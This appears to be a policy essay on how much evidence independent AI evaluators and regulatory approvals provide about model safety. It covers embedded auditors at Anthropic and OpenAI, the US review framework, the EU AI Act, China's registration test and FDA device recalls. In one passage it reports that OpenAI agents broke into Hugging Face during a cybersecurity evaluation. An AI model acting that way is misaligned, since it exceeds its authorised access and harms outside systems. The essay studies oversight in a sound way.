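In September 2026, leading AI companies began to promise outsiders much more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its progress and proposed that every frontier company host a team of outside evaluators with ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

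Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered to let evaluators publish their findings. Under these terms, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access that a company gives its own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees. Most of their other conditions would raise r:

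- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- **Several evaluators.** Companies should host more than one organisation and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- **Publication.** Companies should have only a limited time in which to make redactions, and should make them only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators should also be able to go directly to the company's board.
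- **Protection.** Evaluators need safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unwelcome.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, including METR and Transluce. They know the difficulties first-hand and would also benefit from the conditions.

The argument for embedding mainly concerns d. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using it internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Apollo, tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many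 risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can study those procedures by prompting the model. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but it is still hard to see how an outsider could check internal use unless the company gave them access.

Critics doubt that people who work inside a company will be willing or able to criticise it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go for drinks with the staff and become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The conversations that help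 auditors find flaws may therefore also make them reluctant to report those flaws.

Whether embedding an auditor is worthwhile depends on how much less likely the auditor becomes to report the flaws it finds. Suppose an outside auditor finds 40% of flaws and reports 90% of those, while an embedded one finds 80% but reports only half because it has grown close to the developer's staff. The likelihood ratio of a pass is about 1.56 for the outside auditor and 1.67 for the embedded one. In this example, embedding becomes the worse choice only if it cuts the reporting rate by more than half. But the drop from 90% to 50% already removes almost all of the benefit of better access.

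*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

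The strongest objection is that the company can revoke an evaluator's access. This applies even to evaluators who take no fee and have no friends at the company. They still need access to do their work, and fear of losing it gives them a reason to soften a report.

### The first embedded assessments

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had desks and equipment at Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic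 has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic did have a veto when METR reviewed the sabotage report earlier in the year.

A large assessment soon tested the arrangement's redaction terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

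METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The contract allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, which covers more than the categories in Amodei's proposal. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is commercial, but it is also a plausible safety concern for anyone who wants the industry to slow down.

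The redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even its estimate from benchmark scores, 1.9 times the earlier rate, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland (White, 2026) refused to supply the missing information and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

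METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. This right is very valuable. Suppose the auditors in the earlier example find 80% of flaws, but the developer suppresses half of those findings. To protect trade secrets, it also removes something important from half of all other favourable reports. If the auditors always disclose that something important was removed, a favourable report without a redaction notice has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, the same as if the developer suppressed nothing. A favourable report with a notice has a ratio of 0.95, so it is practically worthless. Without the right to disclose, readers could not tell the two apart, and any favourable report would have a ratio of about 1.6.

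The notice in METR's report is less damaging than this because Anthropic removed evidence but did not change the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a more reassuring notice that the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

METR has published bad news about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk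 Report*, 2026).

That review drew partly on private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

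These criticisms show that METR's r is well above zero for objections to a company's reasoning. They cannot show how high it is, because the public cannot see any flaws that METR found but did not report. METR also has not yet had to publish a finding that would stop a profitable launch.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. METR's first assessment, for example, covers a single large training run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work may make the models safer without telling the public much about them.

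Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited to what the assessment needs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule may prevent errors, since an employee can be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo publishes from its interviews, the source that Chiodo considers most valuable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

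In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says she thinks it is too early for this, because companies rarely make such claims and there are no settled methods for testing them. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can develop standards from it. The November redactions support her concern, because other researchers can learn METR's conclusion but can't use most of its best evidence to improve on its methods.

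### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues, who studied auditors in Gujarat, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Agreeing on a fixed fee in advance helps a little, because the fee no longer depends on the result, but the developer can still hire another auditor next year.

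A common fund breaks this link if it also chooses the auditor. Developers could each pay a levy, and the fund could assign auditors and keep paying them after a harsh report. The Gujarat experiment tested something close to this, but the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors. If AI developers ran the fund together, they might all prefer lenient auditors.

Insurers have a financial reason to want the truth, since they lose money when an auditor misses a flaw that leads to a claim. But they care only about losses that their policies cover. A catastrophe could far exceed the limit of any policy, and some serious harms might never lead to a claim. An insurer can also respond to bad news by raising the premium without making the news public, so r might be high for reports to the insurer and low for reports to the public.

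A state can pay auditors from taxes and, if it passes the necessary law, give them access that a company cannot revoke. Public funding alone does not provide that access. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because of a fault in the version OpenAI gave it. Governments also have conflicts of interest, especially when they want to use a model themselves or regard its developer as a national asset.

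A public body can check the auditors, whoever pays them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit corporation that decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but lawmakers did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to remove a licence does little unless the overseer also checks the auditors' work. For AI, that would mean repeating some of their tests and reading what the developer redacted. An overseer with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the House of Commons committee and tell the public whether it supports METR's conclusion.

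## What a regulatory approval certifies

A regulatory approval is a legal decision that a product met stated criteria, and it supports a safety claim only as far as those criteria do. If the criteria for Heron's hospital product concerned only record-keeping and labelling, officials could correctly approve it without learning how often it misses a tumour. There is still reason to expect more from an approval than from a voluntary audit, because a regulator may have the legal power to demand the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the House of Commons committee, and to keep a model off the market until the developer hands it over.

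### What gives an approval weight

Even good criteria help only if the authority finds out whether the product meets them. Officials who test Heron themselves may discover flaws that its developer missed. Officials who read the developer's file can catch gaps and contradictions in it. Officials who only confirm that the file is complete will approve nearly every flawed model whose developer submits the required documents.

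Outsiders can seldom watch officials at work, but they may be able to find out how often the authority refuses. Suppose 20% of the products that companies submit are flawed, and the authority refuses 2% of all applications. Even if it never refuses a sound product, 18 of the 20 flawed products in every 100 get through. If q is the share of applicants that are flawed and f is the share that the authority refuses, then as long as f is smaller than q,

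highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval = q / (q − f)

| Applications refused | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability that an approved product is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% |
| 2% | 1.1 | 82% |
| 10% | 2 | 89% |
| 15% | 4 | 94% |

These are upper limits, because an authority that refuses 15% of applications for missing signatures may learn nothing about safety. But a low refusal rate can understate how much the review screens out, because companies often withdraw applications that are going badly or change the product when officials object. A fair count would treat both as refusals of the original product.

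An approval that nobody can revisit or withdraw is evidence only about the version of the model that officials considered.

### From self-declaration to prior authorisation

Legal systems let products onto the market in several ways, which differ in how much the state does before the first sale:

| Form | Who decides that the product meets the criteria | What the state sees before sale | Example |
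|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | Usually nothing | Most stand-alone high-risk AI systems under EU law |
| Registration | The company, sometimes with a review by officials | A form or a file, perhaps with test results | Generative AI services in China |
| Assessment by an accredited body | An organisation that the state has authorised | Little directly, since the accredited body examines the product or its file | Some biometric systems under EU law |
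| Prior authorisation | A public authority | Whatever it demands | New medicines |

A self-declaration is not really an approval, because no authority makes a decision, although a customer who sees an official-looking mark may not realise this. "Registration" is the most ambiguous of the four terms, because in some systems a company enters its name in a database, while in others officials examine the application and can reject it.

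The later forms usually provide stronger evidence, but not always. A company's declaration that it meets a precise, measurable limit may give customers better evidence than a ministry's authorisation under a vague standard, if the company expects an inspector to check.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The United States has no approval system for general-purpose AI models. The closest thing to one is in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

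The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can use it to ask whether a model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A high score on the benchmark makes a model eligible for review, but the order does not define a result at which the government should object to the model's release. Heron's developer could complete every step and still truthfully claim only that officials had access to the model for a month. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a completed review might provide no evidence for the claim that Heron gives novices no real help with a pathogen.

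The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the arrangement could miss risks. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks.

The White House completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. Axios pointed out in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework itself is not, but a White House official said this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

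Most of what the public knows about the framework therefore comes from people who attended meetings about it. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the 30 days, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Several officials from different parts of the administration would take part in the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version, which reduces the risk that the public gets a different version from the one the government tested.

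Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that models with openly available weights are exempt. These models were less capable than the best American closed models at the time. But a developer cannot recall an open model or add a filter to copies that other people already have, so finding a flaw before release is especially valuable.

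Even the companies involved have had trouble learning the rules. The White House did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, and Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) quoted one source who said the definition of a covered model amounts to "you know what I mean". The framework also lacked a process for reporting incidents publicly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The organisations argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, since smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the previews.

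On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

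### Is the framework a licence?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. Critics reply that the government has controlled releases anyway. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over a potential jailbreak that researchers had found. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no workable way to restrict access by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions after weeks of negotiation.

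Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed, sent the government names and received feedback on them. It described the step as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

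After further testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a source told Axios that the administration had given the model a "green light". A White House official denied this in Axios' July *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. Ten days later, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, cited one person who expected companies to need explicit government approval for their early-access partners.

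Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime" in Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it de facto licensing.

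The critics are right that the government can stop a release. A company that has seen a competitor lose two products at 90 minutes' notice has a strong reason to agree to a request, even one without legal force. But the White House is also right that it issues no approvals, so there is no approval to use as evidence about a model. A licence normally identifies the product, the conditions and the criteria. The government published none of these for GPT-5.6, so customers waited as they would for a licensed product but had no document telling them what officials had concluded.

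### What outsiders can infer from a release

When the criteria are unpublished, someone who knows only that a company released a powerful model in the autumn of 2026 may be unable to tell whether officials tested it or what they found. Officials may have tested the model and found nothing worrying, or found something serious and accepted the company's safeguards. The model may also have fallen below the threshold, been exempt because its weights were open, or come from a developer that chose not to take part.

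A model's release is not evidence that its cyber capabilities are weak. In September, OpenAI widely released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The relevant safety claim is therefore about the restrictions on the product, and outsiders would need to know whether officials tested those restrictions or only the model.

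A reader who does not know how strict the review is has to average over the possibilities. Suppose the review is equally likely to stop 60% of models with a serious cyber flaw or to stop none. A flawed model then has a 70% chance of release. If models without such a flaw are always released, a release has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises the probability that Heron has no serious cyber flaw from 80% to 85%. That probability would rise to 91% if the government showed that its review stops 60% of flawed models, and would stay at 80% if the review turned out to stop none.

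The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. That is a weaker reason for withholding everything else. Without revealing any questions, officials could say which harms they test for, how many models they have reviewed, and how often they asked a developer to delay or change a release. Outsiders could then use the refusal formula to put an upper limit on the evidence that a release provides.

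### The European Union's duties and the CE mark

The EU's AI Act allows developers to sell general-purpose models without prior approval. Since August 2025, they have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

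Neither notification nor signing the EU's voluntary code of practice counts as an approval. A developer can use the code to show how it complies, but its signature does not mean that officials have checked its compliance. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require changes, and restrict or withdraw a model. If Heron is on sale in Europe in late 2026, a customer can infer that the Commission has not ordered its withdrawal, but this is weak evidence of safety unless the Commission has examined Heron.

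The Act has different rules for "high-risk" systems. Suppose a company builds a tool on top of Heron to rank job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company will have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It will then sign a declaration that the tool meets these requirements, register the tool in an EU database and attach the CE mark.

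For most uses on that list, including recruitment, the company carries out the assessment itself. The CE mark on the hiring tool would mean that the company takes legal responsibility for its claim to have met the requirements, not that anyone else had tested the tool. A developer of biometric systems may need a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, particularly if the developer has not fully applied the relevant standards. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's assessment, often with a notified body. A product can therefore carry the CE mark with or without an outside assessment, and a buyer can check for a notified body's number beside the mark.

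A self-declaration can still have some value. A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). The risk of a fine may discourage knowingly false declarations, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a company that has overlooked a flaw will believe its declaration is true.

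"Presumption of conformity" is a rule about proof, not a finding about the product. European standards bodies write technical standards that give detail to the Act's requirements. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard also meets the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption doesn't apply to requirements outside the standard, and how informative it is depends on how demanding the standard is. Under such a rule, the DNA laboratories that complied with ASB 018 without finding out where their software failed would have been in a strong legal position without anyone learning more about the software.

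The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most uses, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Delays to the standards were one of the main reasons. Until those dates, a CE mark on a product that contains AI shows conformity only with other EU laws, such as those on machinery or medical devices, because companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

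### China's registration test

China requires more before launch. Under 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if its generative AI service is open to the public and could influence public opinion. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, describes the assessment in enough detail for outsiders to calculate what a pass means.

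The company, or a third party it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions cover 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism, several kinds of discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Human reviewers judge one sample, while keyword filters and an automated classifier check others against the same pass mark.

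With a sample of 1,000, a model may give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. If the answers are independent and the graders make no mistakes, the chance of passing one sample depends on the model's true failure rate as follows:

| Unacceptable answers | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% |
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test therefore separates bad models from mediocre ones very well. A model that fails on 5% of the questions is about 37 times as likely to pass as one that fails on 12%. But the test cannot separate mediocre models from excellent ones, because a model that fails on 5% of the questions and a model that fails on one in 1,000 both pass almost every time. The likelihood ratio of a pass for these two models is about 1.

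If Heron received 10 million requests a day like those in the question bank, an 8% failure rate would produce 800,000 unacceptable answers a day. Ordinary requests would probably produce far fewer.

The overall score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. If 1,000 questions were sampled from a bank of 2,000, a risk with 50 questions in the bank would contribute about 25. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on three such risks, about 75 questions, and still pass if it answered the rest well. An overall pass does not show the score for each risk, so someone who cared mainly about one of them would need that score separately.

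In a second part of the test, testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. With 300 questions, that allows 15 mistakes. A model that wrongly answers 3% of such questions passes about 98% of the time, compared with about 57% for one that answers 5% and about 3% for one that answers 8%. Testers also draw at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. Without this limit, a developer could pass by making the model refuse everything that sounded political.

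These calculations probably make a pass look more informative than it is, because the company can write its own question bank and train the model on the same or very similar questions. A model might then score 97% on the bank and much lower on questions its developer had never seen. Officials can correct for this by asking their own questions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that they did so, and that one company failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and passed months later. Failures are a good sign for the test, though a pass on a second attempt deserves less weight.

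A registered service has probably shown that it seldom produces certain kinds of prohibited content. Registration is close to worthless as evidence that the model won't help a novice with a pathogen or scheme against its developer, because the list of 31 risks covers neither.

### Authority and knowledge

Defenders of regulation can argue that an approval should count for more than any other check because it has the state's authority behind it. A company cannot replace a regulator whose findings it dislikes with a more lenient one. The regulator can punish false statements and keep the product off the market. Officials must also answer to courts and legislatures for their decisions, while an auditor who makes a mistake may lose only a client.

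The objection is that an official can have the authority to approve a model without knowing the facts about it. Signing the approval makes it legal to sell Heron without making the model any safer. The approval has the same legal force whether the official spent a year testing the model or never read the file. A court's judgment is similarly binding even when the court got the facts wrong.

The American framework illustrates the objection. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the testing, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Gizmodo reported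 that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports, so other researchers cannot check them for mistakes. These conditions make errors more likely or harder to notice, though they do not reduce the government's power over a release.

Defenders of regulatory approval can reply that the state's powers help regulators learn about a product. A regulator that can compel a company to hand over internal test results will see the unfavourable ones. Inspectors who arrive without warning can find out whether the safeguards a company describes in its application exist. A regulator that can withdraw a product has a reason to keep collecting evidence after the launch, when far more people are using the product than tested it.

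This reply is correct for powers that officials use. Suppose a regulator that only reads companies' files finds 20% of flawed models, while one that compels evidence and inspects finds 60%, and both approve every sound model. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 1.25 for the first and 2.5 for the second. If a regulator has the stronger powers but uses them on only one application in ten, chosen at random, it finds 24% of flawed models, and the ratio is about 1.3. The law gives that regulator the same powers as the thorough one, but its approvals are hardly better evidence than those of the regulator that only reads files. (The threat of an inspection may still deter careless developers.)

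The possibility of withdrawal also affects how much an approval shows. Suppose the initial approval is no better than the lenient check described earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, and so raises the probability that Heron is sound from 80% to 88%. If the authority would find half of the flawed products it had approved within a year and withdraw their approvals, an approval still in force after a year has a ratio of 3.8, and the probability is 94%. If the authority never checks products again, the probability is still 88% after a year, however broad its legal power to withdraw approvals. A customer who has already counted a year without reported incidents as evidence should raise the probability by less.

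Officials also have to use these powers for safety. The government's action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that it can take a model off the market quickly. But earlier in 2026, as Gizmodo noted, it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If officials might block a model because of a dispute with its developer, or clear one because they want to use it, their decisions are weaker evidence about the model. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make these decisions easier to challenge, but the American framework has no published criteria.

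The Federation of American Scientists proposes separating assessment from the final decision. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would independently assess models, and government officials would still decide. These centres have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They do depend on government money, so they are better placed to resist pressure from OpenAI or Anthropic than from the officials who would receive their reports. The proposal's main drawbacks are the time and resources it would require in a review limited to 30 days.

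## How approved AI products have fared

The American reviews of general-purpose models are too new and too secret to have a track record. But companies that make medical devices or run driverless taxis have needed official permission for years, so outsiders can look up what happened to their AI products after approval.

### Clearance by comparison

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices. Most AI devices reach the market through "510(k) clearance", which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The manufacturer does not have to run a new trial on patients.

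Two other routes are more demanding. A company with a new type of device that has no predicate can make a De Novo request, but it must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is mainly for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. Of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, 877 had come through 510(k) clearance and 22 through De Novo requests (RAPS, 2025). "FDA-approved" is therefore the wrong term for almost all of them, though headlines often use it.

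The list of FDA-approved AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 65 new devices in 2018 and 335 in 2025.

Clearance is only as informative as the evidence for the predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. Small losses in performance can also add up. If each comparison allows a drop of two percentage points in the share of tumours a device finds, then after five generations a device might find 80% where the original found 90%, even if officials applied the rule correctly every time.

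### Recalls of AI devices

Researchers had noticed the lack of clinical evidence before they connected it with recalls. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found published reports of clinical studies for only about half of the 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and just 13 of those had a reported clinical study. (A recall may mean a correction, such as a software fix, as well as removal from the market.)

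Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, some more than once. Counting each device in each recall separately, there were 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices.

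The 43% is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices covers when recalls happen, not whether AI devices have more of them. Even the timing comparison is tilted against AI devices, because many were so new that any recall had to be an early one, whereas the comparison figure comes from a study of devices from 2008 to 2017. Lee and colleagues' survival analysis, which accounts for each device's time on the market, implies that about 3.4% of devices have their first recall in the first year, 1.6% a year in the next two, and 0.9% a year in the two after that. This suggests that recalls of AI devices do come early, but it is less certain that they come earlier than recalls of similar devices without AI.

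Lee and colleagues found that products without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled as products with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

The newest follow-up is more cautious. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, went back to the 903 devices from the earlier study, so their work largely re-analyses the same products and is not independent confirmation. The raw figures show a clear difference:

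| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Of the 860 devices without a recall, 57% had a reported clinical study, compared with 30% of the 43 recalled devices. A reported study therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 as evidence that a device will avoid a recall, the same as the lenient check on Heron.

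Part of the difference may come from the kind of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of stand-alone software. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other characteristics, a typical device had an estimated 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. Missing information about a study raised the rate of recall by an estimated 39%, with an interval from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. The true effect could be larger, because the model also adjusts for problems that people reported after launch. If poor testing leads to those problems, and they lead to recalls, the adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing.

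A hospital should treat the lack of a clinical study as a moderate warning about a device, but it can't tell from clearance alone whether a study exists.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed approval from two California agencies to run a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles judged whether the cars could drive safely, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated the passenger service. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Cruise could already offer these rides for free, and charge for them in part of the city at night.

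CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains the decision. Cruise held the necessary DMV permit and had submitted a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan, which covered matters such as how passengers would find the right car and contact the company during a ride. The commission's rules set no minimum standard for how well the cars had driven, but the commission called Cruise's record encouraging because the company had reported five collisions and no injuries under its existing commission permit.

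San Francisco's transport agencies objected, citing 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months of 2022, most of them involving Cruise cars, and cars that had obstructed a fire engine or driven over a fire hose. They also calculated that Cruise's injury crash rate appeared to be much higher than that of human drivers. The commission found the incidents worrying but too anecdotal to change its decision. It rejected the crash analysis partly because it covered only about 790,000 miles and did not account for differences between types of road.

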